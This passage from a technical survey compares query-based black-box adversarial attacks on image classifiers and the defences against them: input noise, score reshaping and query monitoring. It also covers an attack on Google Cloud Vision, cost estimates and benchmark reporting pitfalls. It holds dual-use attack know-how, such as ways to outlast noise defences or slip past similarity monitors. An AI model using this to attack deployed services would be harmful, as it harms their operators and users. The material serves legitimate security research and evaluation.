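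Ranking makes a small difference no easier to detect than a difference quotient does, because both depend on the ratio of $\Delta$ to $s$. When $\Delta$ equals $s$, the typical error in the estimated slope is 1.4 times the true slope, and the estimate has the wrong sign 24% of the time.

Many defences add the noise to the input. On a linear loss, the chance of a wrong comparison is then

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{a}\right)$$

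where $\nu$ is the defender's noise per value and $a$ is the typical difference per value between the two inputs that the attacker compares. With $\nu = 0.02$ and a perturbation bound of 0.05, this gives:

| What the attacker compares | $a$ | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack, mirrored pair of width 0.001 | 0.002 | 48% |
| NES attack, mirrored pair of width 0.01 | 0.020 | 30% |
| Square Attack, square covering 5% of the image | 0.016 | 34% |
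| Square Attack, square covering 0.3% of the image | 0.004 | 46% |

The calculation treats each square as a random direction. Squares affect convolutional networks more strongly than random changes do, so Square Attack should make fewer errors than calculated.

If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, 0.9012 and 0.9016 both become 0.90, so a difference quotient is zero and a comparison ends in a tie. If a rounding boundary falls between two scores that are 0.0004 apart, the reported gap is 0.01 and the estimated slope is 25 times too large, although the ranking is still correct. Repeating the query doesn't help, because rounding gives the same answer each time. Gradient estimation and evolutionary search both need a change to the input that is large enough to alter the reported score.

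### Tests of random noise

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) argue that noise interferes with gradient estimation and local search, and report that a small amount neutralized most of the eight attacks they tried. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) object that this overestimates the protection small noise gives, because the attacker can widen the probes. When the attacker's probes and the defender's noise both had a width of 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 network.

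On undefended Inception-v3, however, widening the probes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the NES attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

In their main test, Qin and colleagues added noise with a width of 0.02 and tuned each attack's width and number of repeated queries to give it the best chance. The budget was 10,000 queries and the bound 0.05. These are the success rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, noise |
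|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 99% | 95% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Bandit | 97% | 52.2% | 98% | 46.4% |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 31.2% | 100% | 46.0% |
| SignHunter | 97% | 77.4% | 97% | 68.6% |
| Square Attack | 98% | 88.4% | 100% | 89.9% |

Neither family of attacks consistently lost more than the other. The parsimonious attack, a local search, lost even more than the bandit attack, a gradient estimator. The NES attack did best on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack on ImageNet.

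In a separate ImageNet test with a fixed query budget, averaging ten repeats of each query raised Square Attack's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9%. The NES attack's rate fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%, because the repeats left it with fewer steps. Its probes in this test were only 0.001 wide, which also explains why it did so much worse here than in the table.

The noise lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. It worked better when combined with adversarial training, cutting Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 50.1% to 27.0%.

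Qin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often noise can reverse a search attack's comparison. The limit has little practical meaning at these settings. With noise of 0.02 and a perturbation bound of 0.05, it is at least 40% for every pair of allowed images and above 100% for most. An upper limit also doesn't guarantee that noise causes any errors, so the experiments are much better evidence.

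### Defences that reshape the scores

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* compares noise with defences that change the scores in more elaborate ways. One multiplies the logits by a new random factor for each query, so that scores from different queries are hard to compare. Another, called AAA, reverses the local slope of the loss, much like the second staircase. The paper's own defence chooses each set of scores so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one, while leaving the top label unchanged. These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 1,000 queries:

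| Defence | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise on the input | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Reversed slopes (AAA) | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Square Attack leads the bandit attack by 39 percentage points against input noise but by less than 3 against gradient confusion. SignHunter, which also relies on comparing scores, does worse than the bandit attack against four of the five defences. Relying on comparisons therefore does not protect an attack when the defender controls the scores.

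Square Attack's remaining successes under gradient confusion took 11 queries on average, so many of them probably came from the striped starting pattern rather than from search. A defence that preserves the top label can't stop an attacker from finding a pattern that already fools the model.

The evidence for gradient confusion is weaker against attackers who adapt to it. On a vision transformer, the better of two adapted versions of Square Attack succeeded on 30.1% of images under gradient confusion and 40.5% under AAA. However, the ordinary L-infinity version reached 33.8% under gradient confusion, so if the adapted attacks used the same norm, the 30.1% figure understates the danger. The defence also changes the model's probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, which matters to users who rely on them.

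Neither this study nor Qin and colleagues' tested a genetic algorithm or CMA-ES, so how well these two methods work against these defences can only be inferred.

### Monitoring for similar queries

A defender can also examine the sequence of queries instead of changing the answers. Qin and colleagues describe two systems that compare each new query with earlier ones, since an attacker's queries resemble one another more than ordinary users' queries do. A third system is designed to infer the attacker's goal. All three need a history of queries, and a long history takes a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to search.

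A monitor that looks for similar queries doesn't depend on whether the model's gradient is useful. Evolutionary search and gradient estimation both produce such queries. In a score-based attack under a bound of 0.05, any two candidates differ by at most 0.1 per value, whichever method generated them. Two probes of the NES attack are much closer, typically about a third of a brightness step apart per value. A monitor that recognizes only near-duplicates should therefore notice gradient estimation with closely spaced probes more easily than evolutionary search, while one that covers the whole perturbation bound should group both kinds of query together. These are predictions from the distances between queries, not measured detection rates. The broader monitor may also flag more harmless queries, such as several photographs of the same scene.

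### A trial on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues tried the NES attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its labels and had no public list of all of them. They tried to make the service label a photograph of skiers "dog".

"Dog" wasn't among the labels for the original photograph of skiers, so the attack had no score to improve and started from a picture of a dog instead. It then alternated between pulling the picture closer to the original and raising the score for "dog", always keeping that label in the list. The final picture looked like the skiers, within a bound of 0.1, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. An earlier version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, which lowered the highest score of any gun-related label.

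These trials show that the attack can work on a commercial service that returns incomplete scores. They can't show how often it works, because the paper reports one image for each goal and no failed attempts. Even ten successes on ten randomly chosen images would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. Ilyas and colleagues also set the perturbation bound at twice the one in their laboratory tests and don't report how many queries they sent to the service.

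The trials also can't show whether an evolutionary method would have done better, because nobody ran another attack on the same images. Dong and colleagues compared methods on Tencent's face service, but only on ten pairs of photographs. A later trial with a different method may not be a fair comparison, because a service's owner can change the model at any time.

### Money and waiting time

Clarifai's 2018 price of \$2.40 per thousand queries gives a rough idea of what attacks would have cost. These figures apply it from the first query on and take the query counts from laboratory tests:

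| Attack on one image | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, untargeted (mean) | 630 | \$1.51 |
| CMA-ES, targeted (mean) | 6,662 | \$15.99 |
| Bandit, targeted (mean) | 25,341 | \$60.82 |
| GenAttack against TVM (median) | 188,416 | \$452 |
| NES attack with labels only (median) | 2.7 million | \$6,480 |

The attacker also pays for failed attempts, which cost \$24 each with a limit of 10,000 queries. Including failures, an untargeted success in the tests by Meunier and colleagues would have cost about \$1.71 with CMA-ES and \$3.62 with the bandit attack, a difference of about \$1,900 for a thousand images.

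Waiting time depends on how many queries the attacker can send at once. If each answer takes 0.2 seconds, Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 takes about 15 seconds when they are sent one after another. CMA-ES averaged 281 queries, in generations of 25. If the service answers 25 queries at once, CMA-ES needs about 11 rounds, or just over 2 seconds, so it finishes first despite using almost four times as many queries.

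Gradient estimators can also run queries in parallel, so the advantage comes from batching queries rather than from evolution. The median targeted NES attack used 231 steps of 50 queries each. It would take 46 seconds if each step's queries ran in parallel and about 39 minutes if all the queries ran one at a time.

A query rate limit can remove this advantage. If the service accepts only five queries per second, Square Attack still takes about 15 seconds, but CMA-ES takes 56.

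## Independent benchmarks and how query counts mislead

In BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the best-performing attacks combine queries with a surrogate model that the attacker owns. Only two of its 29 query-based attacks are evolutionary, so the results provide little evidence about evolutionary search.

### The attacks that came first

The 2025 version of BlackboxBench covers 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. The targets were nine normally trained networks and five trained on adversarial examples. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks under both L-infinity and L2 bounds, for a total of 988 score-based and 630 label-only evaluations. Untargeted attacks were allowed 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000. The L-infinity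 bound was 0.03, tighter than the usual 0.05.

These attacks led on ImageNet against ResNet-50:

| What the model returns | Best random search | Best gradient estimation | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Square Attack | SignHunter | MCG, with a surrogate |
| Labels | RayS | CISA, with a surrogate | CISA, with a surrogate |

PRGF, which also uses a surrogate model, performed nearly as well as MCG. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote the paper that introduced MCG.

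### Why a surrogate's gradient saves queries

An attacker can compute a surrogate's gradient by backpropagation without sending the target a single query. This helps even if the gradient points only roughly in the right direction. On a linear loss with $d$ values, $n$ mirrored pairs of queries give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of $\alpha$ with the true one, it therefore replaces

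$$n = \frac{\alpha^2\,(d+1)}{1-\alpha^2}\ \text{pairs}$$

A cosine of 0.1 means that the two gradients are almost at right angles. But on a full photograph with 268,203 values, getting even this poor a match from queries would take about 2,700 pairs, or 5,400 queries. That one estimate would use more than half of the usual budget.

The attacker still needs queries because the surrogate and the target differ. PRGF steers its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient and uses the target's scores to refine the estimate. In the linear example, 25 random pairs raise the cosine only from 0.1 to about 0.1005, so nearly all the accuracy comes from the surrogate.

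BASES uses several surrogates to shrink the search. It builds each candidate by attacking a weighted combination of them, then adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches ten values instead of 268,203. By Hansen's rule, CMA-ES could learn a full covariance matrix for ten values in about 400 queries, so its main feature could be useful here.

MCG also updates its surrogate during the attack, using earlier queries to make it behave more like the target. CISA, which receives only labels from the target, starts from an adversarial example made on the surrogate and uses the surrogate's gradients to help shrink the change to the input.

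A query count leaves out the effort of obtaining a surrogate. The attacker needs a suitable public model, or enough similar data to train one. *TransferBench* (2025) argues that earlier tests of attacks with several surrogates relied on overly optimistic assumptions about the choice of surrogates and neglected robust targets. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found that existing methods failed to generalize to harder cases and that refining the attack with queries brought little or no benefit.

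A mismatch in training may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks with the same kind of training, but very poorly between normally and adversarially trained ones. The surrogate's advantage also disappeared under the smallest bound they tried, one brightness step, where MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images.

### Two evolutionary attacks out of 29

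BlackboxBench includes two evolutionary attacks. One is the label-only (1+1)-CMA-ES first used against face recognition. The other, CG-Attack, learns from a surrogate what adversarial changes usually look like, then uses an evolution strategy to adapt part of that knowledge to the target. CG-Attack did well, but the comparison can't show how much the evolution strategy and the surrogate each contributed.

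Zheng and colleagues classified the NES attack as gradient estimation. They didn't include a genetic algorithm, differential evolution or plain score-based CMA-ES, so we can't tell from their results whether GenAttack or CMA-ES needs fewer queries than SignHunter.

The benchmark's categories aren't a good substitute for this missing comparison. In untargeted, label-only L-infinity attacks on ResNet-50, random search clearly beat gradient estimation. But the benchmark groups GeoDA with random search even though it estimates the normal to the decision boundary, and groups Triangle Attack with gradient estimation even though it doesn't estimate the normal. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one. RayS searches for small L-infinity changes, so some of its lead may come from the choice of norm.

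### Image size and defences

The supplement to BlackboxBench tests the effect of dimension by varying the size of the whole image, from 32 to 400 pixels per side. Attacks succeeded less often on smaller images. Searching more values takes more queries, as the mathematical result shows, but under an L-infinity bound each extra pixel also gives the attacker another value to change, so a larger image can be easier to attack. Testing search dimension alone would require keeping the image size fixed and varying the number of tiles.

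Zheng and colleagues tested defended models with targeted attacks on ImageNet, using an L-infinity bound of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. Among attacks that use the model's output scores, MCG had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries, and its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. Adversarial training mainly lowered success rates, while adding random noise to the input mainly increased the number of queries.

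When attacks could see only the predicted label, RayS and SFA, which both search by flipping signs, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence. Three attacks that estimate the normal to the decision boundary in a lower-dimensional space reached about 40%. The 70% figure is surprisingly high for targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks. In tests by Meunier and colleagues, the best attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on only 42% of images under a similar bound, even though it could see the network's scores and any wrong answer counted as a success. The networks and budgets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but the higher figure is worth reproducing before anyone relies on it.

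### How failures disappear from the mean

The mean and median query counts in BlackboxBench cover only successful attacks. Qiu and colleagues give the mean both ways, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters. If a share $p$ of attacks succeeds with a mean of $m$ queries, and every failure uses the full budget $B$, then the mean over all images is

$$p\,m + (1-p)\,B$$

On ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, this gives:

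- (1+1)-ES: $0.7068 \times 88.5 + 0.2932 \times 10{,}000 \approx 2{,}995$
- CMA-ES: $0.9987 \times 281.2 + 0.0013 \times 10{,}000 \approx 294$

Both results match the published means to within a query. The (1+1)-ES appears about three times cheaper when only successes count, and about ten times more expensive when all images count. The same reversal occurs at every bound in the untargeted tests:

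| Bound | (1+1)-ES, successes only | CMA-ES, successes only | (1+1)-ES, all images | CMA-ES, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,008 | 1,882 | 8,010 | 3,219 |
| 0.03 | 220 | 664 | 5,245 | 701 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 281 | 2,994 | 294 |
| 0.07 | 69 | 125 | 1,417 | 125 |
| 0.09 | 22 | 60 | 495 | 60 |

The (1+1)-ES could have a lower mean query count over its successful attacks without using fewer queries on any image, because the mean for CMA-ES also includes harder images on which the (1+1)-ES failed.

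Including the failures creates a different problem, because the mean then depends heavily on the query budget. At a bound of 0.05, failures account for 98% of the (1+1)-ES's mean query count over all images. If the budget had been 100,000 queries and none of the failed attacks had succeeded with the extra queries, the mean would have risen to about 29,400.

Zheng and colleagues compare how hard different networks are to attack by dividing the mean number of queries in successful attacks by the success rate. This doesn't solve the problem either. On ResNet-50, their ratio is 125 for the (1+1)-ES and 282 for CMA-ES, so the (1+1)-ES still appears to need fewer queries. Dividing all queries, including those from failed attacks, by the number of successes gives about 4,240 for the (1+1)-ES and 295 for CMA-ES. These last two figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who pays for every query.

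### Budgets, easy targets, tuning and luck

A larger query budget can make an attack look slower. Suppose an attack fools the model on 80 of 100 images within 10,000 queries, averaging 500, and on another 15 only after more than 10,000, averaging 40,000. With a budget of 10,000, its success rate is 80% and its successes take 500 queries on average. With a budget of 100,000, its success rate is 95% and the average rises to about 6,700. The attack is the same in both cases, so query counts from studies with different budgets aren't directly comparable.

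Easy targets have the opposite effect. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. The figure of dozens is reasonable for Square Attack against an undefended network at the usual bound, but not at a bound of one brightness step, where Square Attack failed on 69% of the images in BlackboxBench. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random noise alone often succeeds at bounds of 0.05 and above, and they tested no adversarially trained networks. Zheng and colleagues found that newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50. Their published summary of leading attacks is for ResNet-50, so the ranking could differ on a harder target.

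Running every attack through the same code doesn't ensure equal tuning. Zheng and colleagues took settings from the original papers where they could, but those settings may suit a different network or budget. Their version of the NES attack succeeded on only 79% of images at a bound of 0.125. Qin and colleagues tuned the width of the probes and reached 100% on undefended ImageNet images at a tighter bound of 0.05, with 10,000 queries. The networks may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the benchmark's settings weakened the NES attack.

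Evolutionary attacks also depend on random draws, so a single run can give an unusually good result. Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Zheng and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 photographs. The attacks ranked the same each time, although results for individual images varied widely. Chance matters more in smaller studies. If the true success rate is 90%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 images and about 4 points with 50.

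### What a fair comparison reports

The 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues distinguishes two ways to compare search methods. A fixed-budget analysis gives every method the same number of evaluations and compares the results. A fixed-target analysis sets a level of performance and compares how many evaluations each method needs to reach it.

The two analyses can favour different attacks. In the ResNet-50 test with a bound of 0.05, the (1+1)-ES took 17 queries to fool the model on half of the images and CMA-ES took 21, so the (1+1)-ES is slightly ahead with a fixed target of 50%. Only CMA-ES reached a 90% target within 10,000 queries. It also did better with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, fooling the model on 99.87% of the images, compared with 70.68% for the (1+1)-ES.

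A study can report both fixed-budget and fixed-target results by plotting the share of all attacked images on which the attack has succeeded after each number of queries. The curve's height at a chosen number of queries is the fixed-budget result, and the number of queries at which it reaches a chosen success rate is the fixed-target result. Failed attacks stay in the total, and readers can pick the budget that matters to them. For label-only attacks that keep shrinking the change to the image, a study can instead report the size of that change after each number of queries, or the number of queries needed to bring it within the bound.

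According to Dong and colleagues, a complete evaluation also specifies the target, what the attacker can see, the unit for measuring the attack's effort, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs. They recommend reporting medians, interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the results) and confidence intervals across runs, and using statistical tests to compare methods.

They also point out that studies of evolutionary attacks often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the evolutionary search contributed. To find out whether it saves queries on images, a comparison would need to give each attack:

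- the same images, bound and loss
- the same tiling and the same random starting patterns
- access to the same surrogates, or to none
- the same amount of tuning, on a network other than the target

Dong and colleagues call for a unified benchmark that measures both trustworthiness and search performance under the same evaluation budget. Much of the code for image attacks already exists in BlackboxBench, which has a common attack loop. Adding a method mainly requires writing the function that generates its next change to the image. A researcher could use BlackboxBench to compare GenAttack and diagonal CMA-ES with Square Attack and SignHunter on all 14 networks.
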